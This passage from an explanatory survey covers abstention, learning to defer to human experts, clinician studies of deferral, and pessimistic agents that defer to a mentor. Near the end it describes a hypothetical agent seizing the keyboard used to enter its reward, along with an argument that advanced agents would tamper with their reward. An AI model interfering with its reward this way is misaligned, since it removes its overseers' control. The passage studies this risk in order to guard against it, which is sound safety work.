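| Halfspaces (a flat boundary between two classes), no noise | Gaussian (bell-shaped) | d^O(log(1/ε)) | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or random bits | about d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) | about d^(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
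| Parities | Any | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Halfspaces | Any | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | At least exponential in d | At least exponential in d |

Some of these algorithms are efficient only in theory. For the intersection of two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the exponent in the running time is about 6,400 if the learner may refuse the whole test set and about 640,000 for PQ learning, ignoring constants and logarithms.

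Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that an efficient algorithm for refusing whole test sets yields one for rejecting individual inputs, and vice versa, without assumptions about the distributions, although the first task might seem much easier. If a learner refuses a test set, it has detected some difference between the training and test inputs. Their algorithm uses this difference to divide the inputs into regions and runs the learner again in each. It answers in the regions where the learner accepts and rejects those that contain almost only test inputs. Halfspaces become efficiently learnable for any distribution if the learner may also ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

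### Abstaining on planted inputs

A diagnostic system usually has to decide about each patient on arrival, so it can't wait for a complete test set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of cases in which an adversary can plant any number of inputs among ordinary ones from a fixed distribution. The learner is never told which ones were planted. It predicts or abstains on each input, then sees the correct label. All the labels follow one rule from a known class. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts against it only if the input was ordinary.

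For thresholds, perfect selective classification is enough. The learner makes no mistakes and, over a million cases, at most about 28 unnecessary abstentions on average. An adversary can still force endless abstentions, but these no longer count against the learner.

This strategy fails for ranges, where the surviving hypotheses can disagree almost everywhere. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner make some mistakes, as long as it learns a lot from each one. Their algorithm tracks the probability that the surviving hypotheses can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way, which measures how flexible those hypotheses are. For each new input, it calculates what this probability would become under each of the two possible labels. If the probability would stay at or above 60% of its current value under both labels, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that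 would leave the probability higher, so a mistake reduces it by at least 40%. For a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm makes on the order of d² log T mistakes in T cases and at most 6d unnecessary abstentions on average.

Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities for all values of k into a weighted sum. This reduces the bound to d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes, with at most two unnecessary abstentions on average. For d = 10 and a million cases, the bound is 480 mistakes.

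Both algorithms need to know the distribution of ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that without this knowledge, mistakes and unnecessary abstentions together must grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Their proof divides the T cases into √T blocks. One block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, and the others contain planted inputs. The learner can't tell which block is ordinary, so each abstention has a 1/√T chance of counting as unnecessary. Each block contains one rare positive input that earlier blocks don't help to identify, so each prediction has roughly a 1/√T chance of being wrong. Over T cases, either choice leads to about √T errors.

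*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm that works without this knowledge for every class of finite VC dimension d. Over T cases, its mistakes and unnecessary abstentions each grow roughly as T^(3/4), provided the adversary fixes all the planted inputs in advance. Under the same condition, Blanchard and colleagues later found the best possible trade-off, on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) unnecessary abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1. For a million cases and d = 1, ignoring constants, a learner can make 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 unnecessary abstentions. Essentially the same trade-off is possible if the learner sees no label after it abstains. If the adversary can react to the learner's decisions, the known guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

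These results limit the number of errors but not the computing time. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues assumes exact knowledge of its probabilities, and Edelman and Goel point out that estimating them in the obvious way would take T^O(d) samples. Few results cover noisy labels, although *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives a method for thresholds when some labels have random errors and the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs.

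## Learning to defer: deciding who should handle each case

Selective classification ignores what happens to the cases a system leaves unanswered. Learning to defer sends them to an expert and counts the expert's errors along with the system's. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, credit the first such framework to Madras and colleagues in 2018.

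### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier labels inputs, and a deferral rule decides for each input whether the classifier or the expert answers. If an error by either of them costs 1, the loss of the whole system is

deferral loss = P(system answers and is wrong) + P(system defers and expert is wrong) + average cost of asking.

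The diagnostic system from the earlier examples answers 800 of 1,000 patients and gets 16 wrong. If it also answered the other 200, whose scans are very blurred, it would make 40 more errors, for a loss of 56/1,000 = 0.056. Suppose it defers those 200 to a radiologist instead, and each request counts as 0.05 of an error, so the requests add the equivalent of 10 errors. If the radiologist errs on 10% of the blurred scans, the loss is (16 + 20 + 10)/1,000 = 0.046, and deferring helps. If the radiologist errs on 18% of them, the loss is 0.062, and the hospital would do better to let the system answer every case.

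The best decision for each input follows from comparing the two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the classifier's answer is right, q the probability that the expert's is, and c the cost of asking. Answering costs 1 − p on average and deferring costs 1 − q + c, so the system should defer when

q − c > p.

A system should sometimes answer even when it is unsure. Suppose a certain kind of shadow on a scan is so ambiguous that the system is right 55% of the time and the radiologist 57%. With a penalty of c = 0.05 for deferring, the radiologist's score drops to 0.57 − 0.05 = 0.52, which is below the system's 0.55, so the system should answer. Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1 would have it abstain.

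A system should sometimes defer even when it is confident. On another kind of scan, the system is right 96% of the time, but the radiologist can also examine the patient and is right 99.9% of the time. With c = 0.02, the expert's side is 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979, which is higher than the system's 0.96, so the system should defer. Under Chow's rule with the same abstention penalty of 0.1, it would answer. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring carries the same penalty for every input.

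In this comparison, q is the expert's accuracy on cases that look the same to the system. The expert may be able to tell those cases apart. For example, a radiologist can know things that don't appear on the scan.

### Why the two parts should learn together

A simple way to build such a system is to train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. This leads to the optimal rule if data is unlimited and the classifier is flexible enough, but it can fail badly with a simple classifier.

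For example, suppose a classifier has to diagnose 600 younger and 400 older patients and can learn only one of two rules. The first rule is right about every younger patient and half of the older ones, and the second is right about every older patient and half of the younger ones. The expert is always right about younger patients and guesses for older ones. A classifier trained on its own learns the first rule, because it makes 200 errors instead of 300. Deferring to the expert then doesn't help, because the expert can only guess for the older patients, and the system still makes about 200 errors. If the classifier instead learns the second rule, which is less accurate on its own, and defers all the younger patients to the expert, the system makes no errors.

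This is a reason to minimize the deferral loss directly, but doing so is hard. The loss counts errors, so a tiny change to a network's parameters usually doesn't change it. Neural networks learn by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the loss, and here most small changes don't show which direction is better.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Should Predict?* that learning to defer is computationally hard even with linear rules. If a flat boundary separates sick patients from healthy ones, an ordinary learner can find one in polynomial time. With deferral, the learner has to find two boundaries, one for the classifier and one for the deferral rule. Even if some pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate clearly below 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

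Their proof uses an expert who always says "healthy". The system then outputs "sick" only if a patient falls on the non-deferred side of one boundary and the sick side of the other. Finding a good pair of boundaries therefore means learning the intersection of two halfspaces, which was already known to be hard. For problems of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method based on integer programming.

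### Adding "defer" as an extra class

For larger problems, researchers minimize a surrogate loss, a smoother function whose minimum should also give a low deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class. A network for K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, which are positive and add up to 1, and the system takes whichever option has the largest output. If q_y is the output for the correct diagnosis and q_defer the output for deferring, the loss on one training case is

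−ln q_y − e · ln q_defer,

where e is 1 if the expert was right about that case and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second rewards the network for deferring, but only in cases where the expert was right.

To see that this gives the optimal rule, consider many patients whose scans look identical. Suppose 70% of them have cancer and the expert is right about 80%. The average loss is then

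−0.7 ln q_cancer − 0.3 ln q_healthy − 0.8 ln q_defer.

A sum of this form is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1.8, so the best outputs are 0.39 for cancer, 0.17 for healthy and 0.44 for deferring, and the system defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would answer "cancer". The largest output always corresponds to the option most likely to be right. Mao and colleagues extend the loss to other costs, such as a penalty for the expert's error plus a fee, by replacing e with one minus the cost.

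The method needs only one network, which helps when data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert that recognizes five of the ten classes perfectly and guesses on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for separately trained networks.

### Two kinds of consistency

A surrogate is useful only if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. It is called Bayes-consistent if this is true when the learner can choose any function. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is Bayes-consistent, using the argument about weights above.

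Real learners choose from a limited class of classifiers and deferral rules, so researchers also ask for realizable consistency. This means that if some classifier and deferral rule in the class make no errors together with the expert, as in the example with younger and older patients, minimizing the surrogate within the class must lead to such a pair. Neither form of consistency implies the other.

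Mozannar and Sontag's own experiments suggested a problem with their loss. They generated 200 random problems, each with two groups of cases and an expert who was good at one of them. With linear models, their loss did no better than separate training. It gained 6.4 percentage points only when they changed it to stop the classifier from learning the labels of cases the expert got right.

Mozannar and colleagues explained why in 2023. Suppose the expert is right about a case, and the network sensibly gives "defer" an output of 0.98 and the correct label 0.01. The loss is −ln 0.01 − ln 0.98 = 4.63, which is very high for a correct decision. The lowest possible loss on this case is 1.39, when both outputs are 0.5. The network therefore has to keep learning labels that it could leave to the expert, and a simple model can't afford to. The 2023 paper proposes a different loss:

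−2 ln(q_y + e · q_defer).

In the same case, this is −2 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.02. If the expert is right, the loss is the same whether the network answers correctly or defers.

Mozannar and colleagues proved that the new loss is realizable-consistent for linear models and many neural networks. In a synthetic test where an error-free linear pair existed, the new loss, unlike the older methods, came close to zero error with enough data. In a noisier test where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best older method 21.4%. But the new loss is not convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution, and Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether it was Bayes-consistent.

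Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They also found a loss with both properties for any bounded cost of deferring. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended these results to several experts. The logarithmic loss that works for one expert doesn't meet the conditions of their proof for two or more, but a version based on mean absolute error does.

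| Loss | Experts | Bayes-consistent | Realizable-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | One | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | One | Yes, proved in 2024 | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues, 2023 | Several | Yes | No |
| Mao and colleagues, 2024 | One | Yes, one version for any bounded cost | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Several | Yes, for one version | Yes |

Both properties concern the exact minimum of the surrogate loss. For networks that only get close, the 2023 paper on several experts gives a bound. If the class contains the best possible solution and the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the deferral loss for n experts is within √2 (n + 1)√ε of its own minimum. With one expert, guaranteeing a deferral loss within 0.05 of the best requires a surrogate loss within about 0.0003 of its minimum. Training a large network doesn't guarantee this, and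 *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its theory doesn't show that training reaches the minimum.

Finite data also makes it harder to learn when to defer, because the system has to learn where the expert goes wrong and a good expert makes few mistakes to learn from. With 10,000 training cases and an expert who errs on 4% of them, one term of Mozannar and Sontag's bound for finite data is as large as if the deferral rule had learned from only 200 cases.

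### Several experts

With several experts, the system compares the expected cost of answering with the expected cost of deferring to each expert and chooses the option with the lowest. Suppose an error costs 1 and the system errs on 18% of cases of a given type. A general practitioner errs on 20% and charges 0.01, and a specialist errs on 5% and charges 0.10. The three expected costs are 0.18, 0.21 and 0.15, so the case goes to the specialist. If the specialist's fee rises to 0.15, the specialist's expected cost becomes 0.20 and the system should answer.

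The methods above train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Two-stage training starts with an existing classifier and trains only a router, which sends each case to the classifier or to one of the experts. This is convenient when the classifier is a large language model that would be expensive to retrain. However, the classifier can't specialize in the cases that the experts find difficult, as it had to in the example with two age groups. Earlier two-stage losses were realizable-consistent only if each expert had a constant cost. Mao and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025, with some additional assumptions when the router has more than two options.

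Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let the system also choose what information the expert receives. The system must choose before seeing that information, and each source has a fee. The optimal policy works out which advice, if any, gives each expert the lowest total of expected errors and fees, and then picks the expert with the lowest total. Suppose an error counts as 1 and a laboratory report has a fee of 0.03. A general practitioner errs on 20% of cases alone and 8% with the report, while a specialist errs on 12% alone and 11% with it. If both doctors charge the same, the general practitioner with the report (0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11) is a better choice than the specialist without it (0.12).

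Montreuil and colleagues show that an obvious surrogate for this problem, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can lead a system to pick the wrong expert. In their example, the first expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way, so the system should use the first expert without advice. But with exponential losses, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system therefore picks the second expert, which has the lower score, because the first expert's score includes its high cost with advice that it would never have used.

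Their alternative uses one expert without advice as a reference. For every other option, the system estimates how often it errs when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If an option errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, and the reference errs on 20% of all cases, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The reference's errors are known for every training case, so the system can still learn from cases where nobody paid for the advice. In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, where all the experts were models, this method had the lowest average cost at every advice fee when training included all the advice. The improvements were small, for example from 0.584 to 0.576 on fact-checking.

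### Decisions that affect later ones

All these methods treat each case separately, but a doctor who adjusts a patient's medication every day makes a sequence of connected decisions. Suppose the system chooses today's dose correctly 90% of the time and the doctor 92%, and that an error has a loss of 1 and asking the doctor a loss of 0.05. The system should then decide. But if a wrong dose today also causes complications that add a loss of 2 later, the expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 if the system decides and 0.08 × 3 + 0.05 = 0.29 if the doctor does, so the system should defer.

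*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes an earlier method by Joshi and colleagues that handles such sequences. The method learns a model of how decisions change the patient's condition and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to defer. It compares the long-run consequences of acting and deferring, so the comparison depends on how well the model predicts them.

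### How people respond when a system defers

Most studies of deferral simulate it by combining past decisions made by people and AI systems. A prominent example, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), tested CoDoC, a system that chooses between an AI model's opinion and the usual clinical process. The study compared CoDoC with breast screening in the UK, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

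These benefits are large, but they come from past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting "hypothetical". The clinicians had read those mammograms in their normal work, without being told that an AI system had deferred to them. The calculation assumes that being told would not have changed their decisions.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption by asking 198 people recruited online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant saw 80 images that an AI system had deferred. For each image, they learned that the system had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither.

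Participants classified 58.4% of the images correctly when they saw no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the system had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people may have concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Showing the system's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. On images that the system had misclassified, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

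The experiment also shows why an expert's overall accuracy is a poor guide to when to defer. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti images were right about 96% of the time, while the online participants did barely better than chance on the deferred images. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different people and the researchers had chosen the images so that the AI system was wrong on about half of them. People and the AI system also tended to fail on the same images. When participants didn't see the system's prediction, they correctly classified 66.3% of the images it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

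In medicine, the same kind of message had a worse effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, described in online case reports based on real records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For six more patients, about half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions. For the other clinicians, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

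The table gives the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They also still saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have distracted them from the hidden one. Such distraction could explain some of the difference from the Serengeti experiment, where each image required only one decision.

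Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. That suggests training could help, but the group with AI experience also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small for a formal comparison. Bondi and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other tasks or more expert participants. Neither experiment took place in a working hospital or conservation project.

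These results affect the optimal rule because q has to be the expert's accuracy after the system defers. Suppose a system is correct on 58% of a group of decisions. If clinicians are correct on 62% without AI, a designer who relies on past records will have the system defer. But if their accuracy falls to 55% when they see the message, the system should answer. The study's drop from 62% to 55% is only a rough guide because it was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was significant.

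### Scarce labels, tired experts and limited time

Training a deferral system requires labeling each case with both the correct answer and the expert's own answer. For a chest X-ray, the correct answer might come from a panel of three radiologists and the expert's answer from a radiologist who wasn't on the panel. Collecting both labels is expensive, and hospitals rarely have them for every case.

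Mozannar and Sontag tried to reduce the number of expert labels needed. They used people's answers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to train a model that predicts when people make mistakes, and used its predictions in place of real answers for 50,000 other images. The people were right about 95.2% of the time on their own. The combined system reached 96.3%, with the classifier answering about half the images, while a system with separately trained parts reached 95.1%. But if the predictions are systematically wrong for some kind of image, the deferral rule will be wrong there too.

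The theory also assumes that the expert's accuracy doesn't change. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If a system correctly clears 78% of the same women and only accuracy matters, it should defer in the early morning and answer in the late morning. A system that uses only the radiologists' average of about 77% would never defer, even in the early morning, when they are more accurate than it is.

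Mou and colleagues therefore make q depend on time. Their system uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, and takes into account whether the expert's recent answers were correct. In simulations with images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than a standard system that ignored time. Some simulated experts were modeled on real annotators' accuracy over a session, but no real expert worked with the system.

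The system can measure the expert's accuracy only on cases it defers, and only if someone later checks the answers. When it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it receives no new evidence about her accuracy, so it may not detect that she has recovered. In the implementation by Mou and colleagues, the system keeps using the last result it observed until it defers again.

Different experts may also be available at different times. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a system that learns while in use. The three experts were simulated using human labels, and each was knowledgeable about only four of the ten image classes. The system learned to send images to suitable experts instead of spreading them evenly.

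Because even reliable experts have limited time, Mozannar and colleagues cap the share of cases the system may defer. The best policy is then to defer the cases with the largest positive values of q − c − p until the cap is reached. Bondi and colleagues used a cap of 1% for the Serengeti images. With this cap, a person would check about 1,000 images a month in at most 3 hours, instead of 109,000 images in 302 hours.

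A cap on the average deferral rate doesn't prevent queues. If a radiologist can read five extra scans an hour and 30 difficult ones arrive at once, the last patient waits six hours. The delay from asking therefore depends on how many cases are already waiting, and a system that treats it as fixed will defer too much at busy times. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies online learning with language models and congested experts.

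### Average losses and unfamiliar cases

Even if all these assumptions hold, the deferral loss, like selective risk, is an average that can hide poor treatment of some groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often systems that flag hateful or offensive tweets wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate for both groups. When they combined the two by comparing separately trained confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.45. Designers can constrain the system to equalize error rates between known groups.

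An average also gives little weight to rare dangers. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a disease that the system always misses and the expert always recognizes. Missing every case adds only 0.0001 to the deferral loss. If the system could catch these cases only by deferring an extra 1% of patients, with a penalty of 0.05 per deferral, this would add 0.0005, so the optimal rule leaves the disease undetected. A larger penalty for missed diagnoses can change this decision, but only if the training data contain enough cases for the system to learn which patients are likely to have the disease.

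Learning to defer offers even less protection against cases unlike any in the training data. The consistency results assume that the distribution of cases and the expert's behavior stay the same after training. When the hospital in the earlier example buys a new scanner, the classifier remains confident but is right on only 85% of the new scans it would answer. If the deferral rule still estimates that the classifier is right 98% of the time and the radiologist 95%, it lets the classifier answer. The radiologist may still be right on 94% of the new scans, in which case the system should defer them.

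Detecting that a scan is unfamiliar would not be enough to decide who should handle it either. The radiologist may be just as confused by a new kind of image, and the system has no past answers on such images from which to estimate q. Training on the deferral loss teaches a system which of two known decision-makers is better on known kinds of cases, but it doesn't train the system to ask for help just because it has never seen anything similar.

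## Pessimistic agents that hand control to a mentor

An agent that adjusts a patient's medication every day can make irreparable errors, and its designer can't list them all in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent for such settings. It learns during a single run with no resets, and at any step it can ask a mentor to choose the action. The designer doesn't tell it which outcomes are bad. The agent assumes the worst about what it hasn't experienced, whereas the R-max algorithm assumes the best.

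### The worst case among plausible world-models

The agent starts with a set of world-models, which may be infinite as long as its members can be put in a numbered list. Each model uses the whole history so far and the agent's next action to give the probability of each possible observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because models can use the whole history, the agent never has to see exactly the same situation twice. The agent gives every model a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

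The designer sets the agent's pessimism with a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

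The expected reward is a weighted average of all future rewards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose the agent has three world-models and can either continue a patient's usual drug or switch to a new one:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Expected reward, usual drug | Expected reward, new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 8% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
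| C | 2% | 0.60 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models and chooses the new drug, which scores 0.88 against 0.69 for the usual drug. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent makes the same choice. Models A and B together cover 98% of the weight, so it ignores model C, and the worst cases are 0.85 for the new drug and 0.65 for the usual one. With β = 0.99, it has to include model C, so the new drug's worst case drops to 0 and the agent stays with the usual drug.

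A higher β is not always better. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which always planning for the worst possible outcome made agents perform worse.

### When the agent asks

A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. The agent keeps a second posterior over mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts.

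To decide whether to query, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior weights. It calculates X, the expected reward if this mentor acted in this world from now on, and compares it with Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It queries the mentor if

X > Y + Z,

where Z is a random positive number, for example one between 0 and 2. It also queries whenever Y = 0, which means that every policy might earn nothing.

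In the example with β = 0.99, Y is 0.60. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would continue the usual drug. If the agent draws model A, X is 0.70, and Z is small enough to trigger a query 5% of the time. Counting all three models, the agent queries on 4.7% of steps, even though the mentor would do what the agent already plans to do. This happens because the agent judges its own plan by the worst model and the mentor's by a random one. As the models' estimates for the usual drug converge, the gap between X and Y closes and the queries stop.

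### Performance in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the expected reward of the agent's policy eventually falls below that of the mentor's policy by at most an arbitrarily small amount, and the probability that the agent queries the mentor approaches zero. They assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

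The proof relies on wrong world-models either losing weight or coming to agree with the truth about the actions the agent sees. If the mentor's policy kept looking better, the agent would keep asking, and its top models would come to predict accurately what that policy earns. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor would then be close to its true value. Since the agent always picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, its own policy must be about as good as the mentor's or better.

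Neither result gives a time limit. The number of queries can also be unlimited even if the query probability approaches zero. If the probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would ask about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion, and it would never stop asking.

The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state, so it doesn't rule out irreparable errors such as choosing Hell in the Heaven or Hell problem. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove a separate theorem about safety.

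### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The theorem concerns any event E that a program can detect from the history and the latest action, within a limit on time and memory. The designer needs only a rough idea of how hard E is to detect, so that the set of world-models can include models that track it. Nobody has to write the detecting program or know what E is.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor does so or E never happens. The probability that this fails at any point in the agent's life is at most

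(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and c_E measures how much less weight the agent gives to a rival model μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens, after which every reward is zero.

Until E happens, the rival predicts every observation exactly as well as the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. While the rival is in the top set, any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore chooses a policy with a positive pessimistic value or, if there is none, queries the mentor.

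The protection can fail only if misleading observations reduce the true model's weight so much that the rival drops out of the top set. This is unlikely, because the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.5. If the rival takes 20 more bits to describe and each bit halves the weight, c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. To keep the risk at 1%, the designer needs

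1 − β = 0.01 × 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The rival's weight is then 100 times the share that the top set may leave out, so the protection could fail only after the true model had lost 99% of its weight. The agent must plan for the worst case among models that together cover 99.9999995% of its posterior. Each extra bit in the description of E halves the permitted 1 − β.

The same 1% covers all events with a c_E of at least 2⁻²⁰ together, because their protection depends on the same weight. But the agent also avoids every harmless new event of the same simplicity.

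A prior weight of 0.5 on the true environment is high for an agent that considers many possible environments. If the prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead, 1 − β has to be below 10⁻³⁸. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can choose all the actions at first. The posterior after this period then serves as the new prior, and the true environment's weight in it could be quite large.

The theorem also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, if a program can identify such actions within the limits. Causing E also doesn't look useful to the agent as a step toward another goal, because the pessimistic value of causing E is zero.

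Delayed harm is more difficult because the theorem covers events that occur as soon as the agent acts. In a post about the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) points out that "taking an action that will eventually cause E" is also an immediate event, but it may be much harder to detect than E itself. A program can easily check whether a patient has received a certain drug, but to check whether the drug will kill the patient next year, it may have to simulate the patient.

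### More than a copy of the mentor

An agent that only copied its mentor would also avoid unprecedented events. Cohen and Hutter asked whether their agent becomes indistinguishable from the mentor as β approaches 1, and found a simple counterexample. At every step, whoever is in control chooses heads, which earns 1, or tails, which earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 0.75 per step on average.

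Whatever β is, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half. Alternating strictly between heads and tails wouldn't be good enough, because the agent has to match the mentor's expected reward from every step onward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an alternating agent about to choose tails has an expected reward of only 0.737. An observer who watched long enough could become 99% certain that the agent was not flipping a fair coin.

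This shows that the agent can outperform a mentor who ignores an obvious pattern. For complex tasks, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to use any pattern that its observations make at least 99% certain, and they think people very often miss such patterns.

99% pessimism gives almost no formal protection. With β = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.5, the bound on the failure probability exceeds 100% for any event with a c_E below 0.02. At the β needed for c_E = 2⁻²⁰, the argument covers only patterns that are at least 99.9999995% certain. In his post, Cohen acknowledges that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might not be very useful. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah compares pessimism with penalties on an agent's impact on the world. He doubts that a method that ignores human values can rule out every catastrophe and still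 be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

Cohen thinks a much lower β could prevent one important danger. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's reward, and two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, reward depends on how satisfied these people are, and in the other, on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is true. The thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* argues that, under several assumptions, sufficiently advanced agents would probably have the incentive and ability to interfere with their reward in this way, with catastrophic results.

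A pessimistic agent whose top set includes both models expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because that would not satisfy anyone in the office. The two models only need enough weight to be in the top set, so β doesn't have to be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation for their approach, not as a settled result.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect without calculating a worst case. Their agent averages over its world-models and maximizes expected reward, like any Bayesian agent. It is pessimistic because some of those models predict rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long period of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new, while some of its models still predict a large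 loss.

The prior includes every environment that a computer program can simulate. A model that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler models get more weight. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward, uses the same kind of prior.

A mentor takes over in two situations:

- **Safety override:** if the expected reward of the agent's best policy is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
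- **Exploration:** at step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

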